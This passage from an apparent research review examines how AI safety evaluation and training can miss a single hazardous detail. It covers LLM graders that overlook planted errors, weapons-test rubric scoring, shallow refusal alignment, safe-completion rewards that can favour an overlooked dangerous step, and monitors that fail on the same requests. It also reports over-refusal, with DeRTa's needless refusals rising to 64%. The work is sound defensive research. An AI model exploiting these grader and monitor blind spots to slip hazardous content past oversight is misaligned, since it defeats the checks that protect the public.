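On a ten-point scale, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, average harmlessness over five categories rose from about 4.9 with ordinary DPO to 5.9 with the token scores, while helpfulness fell from 5.61 to 5.42. The researchers call this exploration preliminary. The categories were broad, including insults, social bias and physical harm, so the result doesn't show that the method works for a single technical detail. The weighting could even make training less effective for such details, because FineHarm may leave numbers unlabelled. If the monitor therefore gives a hazardous number a score near zero, training barely changes that number's probability, whereas ordinary DPO would have made it slightly less likely along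 with everything else.

### Judging by the difference that matters

Other researchers keep one verdict per answer but try to base it on the right evidence. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers so that one quality, such as factual accuracy, became better or worse while the rest changed as little as possible. They added these pairs, which are much like those used in minimal-edit tests, to the training data. They also put pairs of answers under unrelated questions and labelled them as ties, so that the reward model would learn not to prefer an answer for its style alone.

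The method improved accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs by up to 13.2%. Those pairs mostly test the choice between refusing and complying, so the gain doesn't show that the model notices small hazards. Someone could adapt the method by pairing answers that differ only in whether they include step Y, but they would first have to identify which details are dangerous.

Chen and colleagues designed RIGHTDIFF to look for the decisive difference between two answers. It is a *generative reward model*, a language model that writes out an evaluation before choosing the better answer. It lists the differences, marks each as material or immaterial, turns the material ones into criteria, and judges both answers against them. In the training data, a difference counts as material if it affects factual correctness, the validity of the reasoning or compliance with explicit instructions. Length and formatting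 normally don't count. Harm isn't included in this definition, so RIGHTDIFF could class an accurate but dangerous sentence as immaterial.

During training, RIGHTDIFF receives no reward for a wrong verdict. For a right one, the reward is its average match score across K points of reference evidence. If there are five points and it reaches the right verdict while missing the decisive one, it can still get 0.8 by matching the other four perfectly. The decisive point counts for no more than the others, which is a milder version of the problem with averaging token scores.

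Models do sometimes reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. When the STEP-GRM researchers rewarded a model only for its final verdicts, its verdict accuracy rose from 72.75% to 74.93%, but its accuracy on individual criteria fell from 58.62% to 54.28%. Chen and colleagues then added reference rubrics and a second model that checked each criterion without seeing the final verdict, which raised verdict accuracy to 76.68% and criterion accuracy to 65.75%. The comparison used general human feedback, and neither this system nor RIGHTDIFF was tested on pairs that differ by one rare, severe detail. Systems that work only from the differences between two answers would also miss a hazardous fragment that appears in both.

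Scoring each answer on its own avoids that gap, but the scale has to account for severity. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) includes a training rubric that grades answers to harmful requests from 1 (no harmful help) to 5 (everything requested). An answer that "essentially refuses but leaks a minor risky detail" gets a 2. The scale measures how much of the request an answer fulfils and has no grade for a mostly harmless answer that supplies the one detail the user was missing. A grader might call that detail minor and give a 2, or call the answer incomplete and give a 3.

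## Tests of LLM graders and rubrics with planted errors

Researchers can test an LLM grader much as they test a reward model, by changing one detail in an answer and checking whether the score falls. So far they have mostly planted factual errors, such as wrong doses and numbers, which don't require anyone to write dangerous content. Graders miss many of these errors, often because the rubric doesn't cover the changed detail. They could miss a hazardous detail for the same reason.

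### How to plant an error

The researchers start with an answer they believe is correct and add one error. A simple program can do this, for instance by replacing a number, which leaves little doubt about what changed. Language models can plant subtler errors, but they sometimes make a different change from the one requested, or describe an error without inserting it, so people have to check the results.

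The grader then usually marks the two versions separately. If the altered version scores lower, the grader has caught the error. If the scores are equal, it has missed it, and sometimes the altered version even scores higher. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, summarize the results as

(pairs caught + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs,

where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

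A grader that marks everything down would look excellent if only the altered answers counted. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, therefore uses

Δ = share of faulty versions flagged − share of correct originals flagged.

A grader that flags everything catches every error, but its Δ is zero. Some studies also include harmless edits that shouldn't change the verdict, such as a paraphrase or a trailing zero after a decimal point.

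### The FBI study

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large test, using a test set called FBI. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, answered 500 prompts and then altered its own answers as instructed. Students compared each altered answer with the original and accepted an error only if it should lower the score. Of the 2,400 altered answers in the final set, 1,884 contain an error from one of 22 categories, such as a wrong unit or a missing fact, and 516 have only harmless changes.

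On average, the graders missed more than half of the drops in quality. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's results for four ways of grading. The last column is the share of harmless changes that affected the verdict.

| Method | Writing errors missed | Factual errors missed | Instruction errors missed | Reasoning errors missed | Reactions to harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score one answer and explain | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 29% |
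| The same, with a rubric | 85% | 73% | 80% | 33% | 4% |
| Choose between two answers, with detailed rules | 64% | 42% | 61% | 32% | 28% |
| Score against a reference answer | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% | 37% |

The rubric seems to have made the grader miss more factual errors, but it also made the grader react to far fewer harmless edits. Without a rubric, the score changed for 46% of factual errors and 29% of harmless edits, a difference of 17 points. With the rubric, it changed for 27% of factual errors and 4% of harmless edits, a difference of 23 points. The rubric scores ran only from 1 to 3, which leaves little room for a small deduction, and a scale from 1 to 5 helped slightly.

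Giving graders a reference answer helped most, partly because any score below full marks then counted as catching the error, which favours strict graders. Llama 3 70B missed at most 5% of the errors in any of the four groups, but it gave full marks to only 13% of the answers with harmless changes. Many open questions also have no reference answer.

Doddapaneni and colleagues then had another model read the grader's explanations in cases where the altered answer had scored as high as the original. In a minority of these cases, the explanation named the error, so the grader had found it without lowering the score. A grader can therefore fail either by missing an error or by giving it no weight, and only the first failure calls for a more knowledgeable grader.

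### Medical answers marked by rubric

Farrow and colleagues applied this kind of test to current medical benchmarks, including HealthBench, for which clinicians write separate criteria for each question. OpenAI's o3 model answered the questions, and a second model inserted one of 13 kinds of error, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction. A program checked that the rest of the answer was unchanged, and a language model checked that the error was present and could plausibly affect care. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined 117 pairs of original and altered answers, with two reviewers for each pair. They judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

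On all three benchmarks, the most common outcome was a tie. HealthBench scored highest, at 0.599, so the original beat the altered version only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost. HealthBench Professional scored close to chance. It has about two criteria per question, compared with more than 11 in HealthBench, so an error is less likely to affect any of them.

Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics detected worst, although the reviewers all agreed that these could change a patient's care. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high left the score essentially unchanged. Rubric writers can foresee that an answer might recommend the wrong treatment, but they can't list every number it might get wrong. Farrow and colleagues had two other recent models regrade the HealthBench answers, and ties remained the most common result. A better grader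 may detect the wrong dose, but if it applies the rubric as written, it can't lower the score for an error that no criterion covers.

A separate experiment on 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers supports this explanation. When the researchers removed the criteria that required checking a specific fact, the share of ties on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%, and the score fell from 0.792 to 0.662.

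They also tried two remedies. The first was to add a criterion for each known kind of error. The grader then caught 90.6% of invented evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors, but it also flagged genuine studies as invented, especially recent ones. The second was to check each claim against search results. In 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties, this found about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the originals. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may have been right.

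Neither remedy carries over easily to hazardous fragments. Writing a criterion for each known hazard misses the hazards no one has thought of. Checking claims against sources is counterproductive, because an accurate step in the preparation of a dangerous compound would pass the check, and its accuracy is what makes it dangerous.

### Faults in what an agent does

An AI agent can also do harm by taking or skipping an action, and its final answer may not show it. Ghafouri studied such cases using MedAgentBench, which has 300 physician-written tasks for agents in a simulated hospital record system. Ghafouri added 15 medication tasks. Each of the 416 faulty runs copied a correct run but introduced one error, such as another patient's record, a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory check.

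Six LLM graders judged the runs, and what they could read mattered more than Ghafouri's instructions. When they saw only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and couldn't tell faulty runs from correct ones. When they saw the full run, including the agent's actions and the record system's responses, they reached a Δ of 0.75 and flagged only 6% of correct runs.

Ghafouri compared them with two ordinary programs: the benchmark's original grader, which checks answers and orders, and a stricter checker, which also verifies that the agent took the required steps. The table gives the percentage of faults each one caught.

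| Fault | Number | Original grader | Step checker | Majority of six LLM graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| Misreported clinical value | 60 | 100 | 70 | 35 |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Wrong clinical code | 60 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Four other types | 198 | 100 | 100 | 90–100 by type, except 85 for ignored results |
| All faults | 416 | 91 | 71 | 87 |

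The original grader caught 91% of the faults. Only the breakdown by type shows that it caught every fault of seven types and missed all 38 skipped checks.

The step checker and a majority of the LLM graders together caught 97%. They miss different errors, since the checker can verify that a required action happened but has no rule for a wrong code, which the LLM graders recognise easily. However, Ghafouri used only originals that passed the checker, so the study did not fairly test how often the checker raises false alarms. The best LLM grader raises enough false alarms that only a quarter of its warnings would be genuine if 1% of runs were faulty.

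The LLM graders had the most trouble with misreported values, where the agent states a number that contradicts the patient's record. Ghafouri read 40 of the verdicts in which a grader wrongly called a run safe, and in nine of them the grader's explanation acknowledged the contradiction. The FBI study found the same pattern two years earlier with older models. Graders did worse on these faults when they could see the agent's own reasoning, which lowered Δ by 0.18. MedGemma, although adapted for medicine, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the five general models missed none.

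Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, applied a similar test to AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. They edited 16 transcripts so that each violated the rubric, and human reviewers had to correct 14 of the edits. Three of the four LLM graders gave the right verdict on 14 transcripts each, and the fourth, Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 (68.75%). This is the planted-error test closest to an actual safety evaluation, but 16 transcripts are far too few to establish how reliable the graders are. Claude Opus 4.5's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

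### A wrong number in the middle

Experiments can be cleaner in mathematics because a program can plant the error and the final answer is either right or wrong. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) examined a measure of mathematical skill that counts a solution only if its final answer is right and an LLM grader approves the reasoning. They made four faulty versions of each of 720 correct solutions. Three graders judged every version three times, and the majority decided.

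| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash accepted | Qwen3.6 accepted | R1-distill accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One wrong number in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer wrong | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The same wrong answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

In the fourth faulty version, the program deleted the last quarter of the reasoning, which lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 points.

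A wrong number in the middle made almost no difference, while a wrong final answer made a large one, at least for the first two graders. Yet both became more lenient when the wrong answer also appeared throughout the solution, even though more of the text was then wrong. They seem to have checked mainly whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. This shortcut works well on ordinary solutions, since right answers mostly come with sound reasoning, so an ordinary test wouldn't expose it. The first version of HaloGuard took a similar shortcut when it judged prompts instead of answers.

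The edits were crude, and Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether later steps depended on each changed number. A lenient grader could reasonably treat some of the edits as typos. The errors in the last row of the table can't be excused this way, because there the answer itself is wrong.

### How rubrics count in weapons tests

In tests of whether a model gives help with chemical or biological weapons, an answer counts as more harmful the more rubric items it contains. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's procedure. A model without safeguards answers each test question five times. A language model then lists the key information in each answer, grouped by topic, and merges the five lists into one rubric, keeping mainly the items that most of the answers share. Each item is worth one point, and an LLM grader counts how many appear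 in the answer under test.

The score is meaningful only relative to the unprotected model's score. When Anthropic paid outsiders to look for weaknesses in its safeguards, it counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least half the unprotected model's average. Cunningham and colleagues kept this rule in January 2026 and added a "strong pass" for answers with at least 75% of the unprotected model's detail. For automated tests, Sharma and colleagues used a lower threshold of a quarter of the average and at least two items, and also required a language model to confirm that the answer addressed the original question.

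Suppose a rubric has 12 items worth one point each, and unprotected answers contain eight of them on average, so the threshold is four. Item G is a quantity in step Y that readers couldn't find elsewhere, and the other 11 items are in textbooks. An answer that contains only G counts as harmless, while one with four textbook items counts as harmful. G changes the verdict only if the answer contains exactly three other items.

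G may not be on the rubric. If it appeared in only one of the five unprotected answers, the merging step would almost certainly drop it as unrepresentative, even though a detail the model rarely produces may well be hard to find.

Anthropic's instructions for writing the rubric favour specific, non-obvious information and give each kind of measurement its own item, so a quantity that most of the answers share gets its own point. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics had difficulty separating general knowledge from actionable information, which could make the results too high or too low. Having a language model write the rubric is also a risk. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a test in which naively generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a grader from 55.6% to 42.9%. Anthropic's method is less naive because it starts from actual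 answers.

### Giving one item more weight

The obvious alternative is to give important items more points. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) writes the general score as

s = w_1·v_1 + … + w_K·v_K,

where v_k is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and the weights w_k add up to 1. An equal-weight count sets every weight to 1/K.

Under the half-of-criteria rule, the weight of a decisive item has to be surprisingly large. Let the unprotected answer contain G, worth w points, and m other items worth one point each. G alone reaches the threshold if

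w ≥ (w + m) / 2, which simplifies to w ≥ m.

It must therefore be worth as much as everything else in the unprotected answer combined, which is seven points in the example. The table compares this with a simpler rule that keeps the equal count but treats any answer with G as harmful.

| Items in the answer | Equal count, threshold 4 | G worth 7 points, threshold 7 | Equal count, with G always harmful |
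|---|---|---|---|
| G alone | 1, harmless | 7, harmful | Harmful |
| Three others | 3, harmless | 3, harmless | Harmless |
| Four others | 4, harmful | 4, harmless | Harmful |
| G and three others | 4, harmful | 10, harmful | Harmful |

The heavy weight makes G dominate the total, so an answer with four to six textbook items now counts as harmless. The override avoids this problem but classes more answers as harmful.

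Medicine has published examples of both approaches, though there the critical item is an error in the answer and not a piece of dangerous help. *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark for clinical AI, adds points for what an answer gets right and subtracts penalties that grow with the severity of each mistake:

score = (credit earned − penalties) / maximum credit.

One scoring method sets the total to zero if an answer contains a mistake in the most severe class. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) instead reports critical errors separately from the score. Case writers specify which errors would be critical before anyone looks at the answers, and graders flag any such error next to the ordinary score, so a high total can't hide it. The paper sensibly warns that an answer without a flag isn't necessarily safe, because the list of critical errors may be incomplete.

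An override works only if the grader notices the critical item. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025) discusses capping the score of an AI system for anaesthetists when it misses a critical risk, and points out that the cap does nothing if the grader misses the same risk. Fine gradations of severity are also hard to apply. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) uses a nine-level scale, but a human rater in a pilot study could reliably distinguish only six levels. A single category of critical items with a short list of examples would probably be easier to apply consistently.

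### Whether one detail can be enough

All this assumes that a single detail can matter a great deal, and there is a serious argument that for weapons it can't. Sharma and colleagues are mainly concerned with non-experts, who can't check what a model tells them. They think such a person would need accurate and highly detailed answers to the vast majority of questions that come up over a long process, so a single correct quantity wouldn't help much. If that is right, counting how much an answer covers is a reasonable measure, and giving G seven points would exaggerate its importance.

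Much of the difficulty may also lie in things a model can't put into writing. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks representing a virology workflow. Half had the internet, and the other half also had leading language models with the safety classifiers turned off. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that watching someone do the work helped more than written instructions.

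So few people finished the trial that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the models. A later analysis that pooled the tasks put the improvement at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a far larger effect on computer-based biology problems, where novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Models thus seem to supply written knowledge more easily than hands-on skill.

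The reply to the objection is that a detail matters most to someone who already has everything else. A simplified model from Sharma and colleagues makes the disagreement easier to see. A process succeeds only if every step does, and they assume a 95% chance of success for a step with full information and 50% with partial information. Imagine a process of ten steps and one detail that completes the information for one of them:

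| Who receives the detail | Chance of success before | Chance of success after |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with partial information on all ten steps | 0.10% | 0.19% |
| Someone with full information on the other nine | 31.5% | 59.9% |

The detail nearly doubles the chance of success in both cases, but it adds less than a tenth of a percentage point for the first person and 28 points for the second. Sharma and colleagues stress that the model is only an illustration. It treats the steps as independent and equally hard, and it doesn't allow for recovering from a mistake by trying again.

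So the two sides can both be right about the detail and still disagree about who is likely to receive it. NSABB members faced much the same question in 2012, when they split over whether Fouchier's data would directly enable anyone.

Expert assessments of written plans give some idea of how many gaps such plans usually have. Anthropic has run trials in which participants had up to two days to plan a hypothetical attack. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), the groups had 8 to 10 members, and Anthropic writes that biodefence experts graded the key steps. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes the company's conclusion that its May 2025 models made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors". This implies that a single error can make a plan fail, so correcting it could rescue a plan with no other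 flaw. But plans with only one flaw seem to be uncommon. *RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on the later Claude Mythos Preview, gives an average of 4.3 critical failures in a virology protocol trial, so correcting one would usually leave several.

These numbers may already be out of date, and the trend makes single details more important. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic now treats several of its models as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds. As people get more of the process right with a model's help, more of them will be missing only one detail.

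None of these studies measures how much a single detail helps a person who lacks only that detail. Researchers could test this safely with an ordinary laboratory procedure. They would remove one step from the written protocol, give the incomplete version to skilled technicians and novices, and then give the missing step to a random half of each group. If the step helped the technicians much more than the novices, a rubric would need different critical items for different readers, because experts and novices may get stuck on different steps.

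## What refusal training and safe-completion training teach about details

If a model never wrote the dangerous step, no guard or grader would have to find it. Refusal training does little to teach a model to leave out a single step, because it mostly teaches which requests to turn down. Safe-completion training can in principle teach this, but only if the grader that scores the model's answers detects the dangerous step.

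### A decision made in the first words

A typical refusal-training example pairs a harmful request with a refusal. The student's question about the history of compound X isn't harmful, so the training data would either pair it with a full answer or not include it. Neither teaches the model to leave step Y out of an otherwise full answer.

Yuan and colleagues show how much a refusal-trained model's response can depend on the wording of a request. They gave OpenAI's o3, one such model, two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. It answered the neutrally worded one in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

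*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024), by researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent, examined Llama 3 8B's replies to 800 prompts designed to get past its training. The model refused 480 times, and in 478 of those replies the refusal appeared within the first five tokens.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested how much those first tokens matter. They made base models, which have had no safety training, begin every answer to a harmful instruction with "I apologize, but I cannot". The proportion of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma 7B. A base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can look successful after changing little more than the opening of the answers.

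To see whether real safety training works this way, they compared safety-trained models with their base versions at every token of a set of harmful answers. Their measure was the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as they differ:

D_k = sum over all tokens v of P_k(v) × log(P_k(v) / Q_k(v)).

The safety-trained model gives token v at position k probability P_k(v), and the base model gives it Q_k(v). Suppose each position has only two possible tokens. If training raises the probability of a token that begins a refusal from 5% to 95%, the KL divergence between P_k and Q_k is 2.65 nats. If it raises a later token's probability from 58% to 60%, the divergence at that position is 0.0008 nats.

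For both the Llama and the Gemma model, the divergence was far higher at the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues call this *shallow safety alignment* and offer two reasons for it. First, people who write training examples don't naturally start a harmful answer and then refuse. Second, reinforcement learning scores the model on its own answers. A model that reliably opens with a refusal hardly ever produces the later text for which it could lose reward.

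The measure can miss narrow changes because it averages over many answers at each position. Suppose training had taught the model to avoid one decisive token in every 50 and changed nothing else. With the numbers above, the divergence would be 2.65 at that token, but the average at any position would be only about 0.05. The low values at later positions therefore rule out a broad change in later text but not a narrow one. There is little reason to expect a narrow change, though, because refusal training contains no examples that would produce it.

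### Why later words learn so little

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain the pattern by how training adjusts a model. For each token in a training example, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. This loss pushes the token's score up by an amount proportional to 1 − p, so a surprising token with p = 0.1 gets a push of 0.9, while a predictable one with p = 0.99 gets 0.01. After "I apologize, but I cannot", the rest of a refusal is fairly predictable, so most of the learning happens at the start.

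They also prove a version of this. If the base model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, then at the start of training the gradient of the next-token probabilities there is smaller than

C × √(2ε),

where C limits how strongly the model's parameters affect its scores. They show that this weakens the signal from later tokens both when a model imitates written refusals and when it learns from preference pairs with DPO.

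The measurements support a weaker conclusion than the theorem does. On 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but settled at roughly 0.5. Lyu and colleagues reasonably call this high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible. But a token with p = 0.5 still gets a push of 0.5, so training on a refusal still affects later tokens, though less than the opening ones.

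The same arithmetic suggests that training can teach a model to leave out hazardous details. Suppose a training answer about compound X goes straight from its discovery to the laws on its sale, at a point where the base model would probably have started on step Y. The first token after the jump is improbable, so it produces a large update, however late it comes in the answer. On this account, the obstacle is a shortage of such examples.

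The training schedule also affects how strongly a model suppresses rejected answers. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a schedule called Staged-Competence on the tokens of 200 rejected answers. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with Staged-Competence. These averages cover every token at those positions, so they don't show whether the training suppressed dangerous tokens more than the harmless ones around them.

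### Teaching a model to stop anywhere

DeRTa (Decoupled Refusal Training), the method that *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* proposes, supplies the missing examples of late refusals. The researchers collected 3,000 harmful requests, each with a safe reply r and a harmful answer made up of tokens h_1, h_2 and so on. For a request q, the loss is

−log P(r | q, h_1 … h_k) − sum over t of log P("sorry" | q, h_1 … h_(t−1)).

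In the first part, the model receives the request and a portion of the harmful answer of random length, and learns to continue with the safe reply. In the second, it learns to predict "sorry" as the next word at every position in the harmful answer. Neither part trains the model to produce the harmful tokens.

This method reduced Llama 3 70B's average rate of harmful answers across six kinds of attack from 70.6% with ordinary safety training to 8.8%, and helpfulness barely changed. Because a refusal is of limited use after the model has given a dangerous step, the researchers also applied a stricter standard that counted any harmful step or information as a failure. In almost all cases, the model refused before giving a harmful step. This stricter test is the most relevant of their checks for small fragments, although the requests were harmful from the start and a fragment counted only if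 the evaluator recognized it.

DeRTa also made the model much too cautious. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, needless refusals rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 such prompts to the training data reduced needless refusals to 18.0%, but the rate of harmful answers rose to 13.2%.

DeRTa trains the wrong behavior for a mostly harmless answer. On the student's answer, the second part of the loss would train the model to say "sorry" while it was still describing how the compound was discovered, long before step Y. Even a perfectly timed refusal would cut off the rest of the answer, when the model only needed to skip a sentence.

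*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model's parameters unchanged and adds checks while the model writes. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the unfinished answer and appends to the copy the marker that normally opens the model's turn in a chat. In one version, the model then writes up to 20 tokens after the marker. If they contain a refusal, the software ends the answer. Otherwise, it discards them and the original answer continues. In the other version, the software uses a linear probe on the model's activations at the marker to decide whether to stop.

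This method relies on shallow training. Models learn to refuse immediately after that marker, so their activations there carry a strong signal about harm, even when the marker appears in the middle of an answer. Probes that read those activations reached over 99.5% accuracy on validation data and consistently outperformed probes that read the answer's latest token.

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to comply with harmful requests and collected its answers, which averaged over 3,500 tokens. They gave other models the opening of these answers and checked whether each safeguard would stop the rest. The table shows the range of results across four sets of requests for Gemma 2 9B after 500 tokens.

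| Safeguard | Harmful answers stopped |
|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own training | 0–1.3% |
| Extra training on late refusals, as Qi and colleagues propose | 47.0–61.3% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, short continuation | 79.2–93.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.0–94.9% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 99.7–100% |

The probe also raised few false alarms, at most 1.8% on any of seven ordinary benchmarks and 0.4% on XSTest. But the test texts are long answers to harmful requests, and the paper doesn't report what share of their text is harmful. The probe probably has plenty of evidence after 500 tokens of such an answer, whereas step Y would give it only one sentence. Its training examples, taken every 25 tokens, also seem to be labeled by the whole conversation, so the labels don't show where the harm is.

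The software may also stop an answer too late. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a few harmful tokens may get out first. If the harmful fragment is only 20 tokens long, those few tokens may be all of it. An operator could hold text back until the next check has cleared it, which would add a short delay.

### How safe-completion training scores an answer

OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan and colleagues first changed the policy on wrongdoing, which had required the model to refuse any request that sought or closely resembled advice or instructions. The test is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. For instance, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves commonly work, but not actionable help. If a user states an intention to cause harm, the model should withhold even information it could otherwise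 share.

The next stage produces examples for the main model to imitate. A reasoning model receives a request and the policy, considers how the policy applies, and writes an answer. A judge model discards the unsafe answers, and the main model trains on the rest without seeing the policy. It learns whether to answer directly, answer only in general terms, or decline with a reason and some alternatives.

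In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and two reward models score them. The safety score s is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something in between for borderline, minor violations. The helpfulness score h, also from 0 to 1, gives credit for doing what the user asked or for offering useful alternatives. The reward is

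r = h × s.

An answer with helpfulness 0.9 and safety 0 therefore gets 0. If OpenAI averaged the scores instead, the answer would get 0.45. The table applies both formulas to invented scores for possible answers to the student.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes step Y, which the grader considers severe | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Includes step Y, which the grader considers minor | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
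| Includes step Y, which the grader overlooks | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Leaves out step Y | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores gives an answer no reward if its safety score is zero, however helpful it is. If the scores were averaged, making a dangerous answer more helpful would still raise its reward. Multiplying also gives no reward for a bare refusal, which discourages the model from refusing everything to be safe.

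However, the product isn't stricter in every comparison. Suppose leaving out step Y lowered helpfulness to 0.6, as it might for a user who had asked about the preparation. Under the product, the answer without it would score 0.60 and lose to the one with the "minor" violation, at 0.63, while the average would score both 0.80. Whenever an average ranks a violation above a fully safe answer, the product does too, because h × s is never smaller than h + s − 1. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how severe the grader thinks one detail is.

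What the model learns depends even more on whether the grader notices the detail. In the table, the answer containing the step the grader overlooked gets the highest reward, so training would encourage the model to include that step. In the planted-error tests, graders often missed a single wrong dose or number, and a dangerous number that is correct may be even harder to notice. The reward is also one number for the whole answer, so the model can learn which sentence was at fault only by trying many versions.

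Even so, this method has an advantage over refusal training. It can produce two helpful answers to the same question, one with step Y and one without, and reward the second more.

### What changed in OpenAI's models

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and four answers to each. Safe-completion training made answers to *dual-use* prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, safer than refusal training did. Safety on plainly harmless and plainly malicious prompts stayed about the same overall, with a small decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. One would expect the gain on dual-use prompts, because it is hardest to tell from those prompts whether the answer will be dangerous.

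They also found GPT-5 Thinking safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in much more than their safety training. On the neutrally worded fireworks question, GPT-5 withheld the figures and suggested consulting standards and manufacturers' data.

The severity results come closest to measuring details. A reasoning model rated how harmful each unsafe answer was, without access to OpenAI's policy. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, it rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The controlled pair showed a similar shift. When safe-completion models fail, they tend to give less usable information, which suggests that the training teaches them to leave out specifics.

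Human reviewers, using their own judgment to rate answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, broadly agreed. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer answers that they considered clearly unsafe. The reviewers had good records on knowledge work, but Yuan and colleagues don't describe them as specialists in the prompts' subjects.

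Graders and reviewers may overlook the same details that the safety reward model overlooked during training. If so, the reported results would be evidence of improvement only for the details that graders recognize. Specialists could look for missed details by applying the removal test to a sample of the answers that passed as safe.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, also distinguishes general information from specifics. When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it said that models should never give detailed instructions for building a bomb or violating someone's privacy, although no idea was off limits for discussion. A ban on detailed instructions doesn't clearly cover an answer that is general except for one quantity.

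OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganizes the rules around five values, including harm minimization. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what the model does. Accounting for consequences is the better fit for a single harmful detail, since a short passage can have serious consequences. The update may not change much in practice, though. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases.

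*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on giving safe but informative answers instead of bare refusals. Its own method keeps the decision to refuse and improves the accompanying explanation and alternatives, so it wouldn't help with a harmless question whose answer contains one harmful step.

### Monitors that miss the same requests

Companies combine training with other safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes "defense in depth", with alignment training, blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate layers. Extra layers help most when they miss different requests. If training and a monitor each miss 10% of harmful requests independently, only 1% get past both, but if they miss the same requests, 10% still get through.

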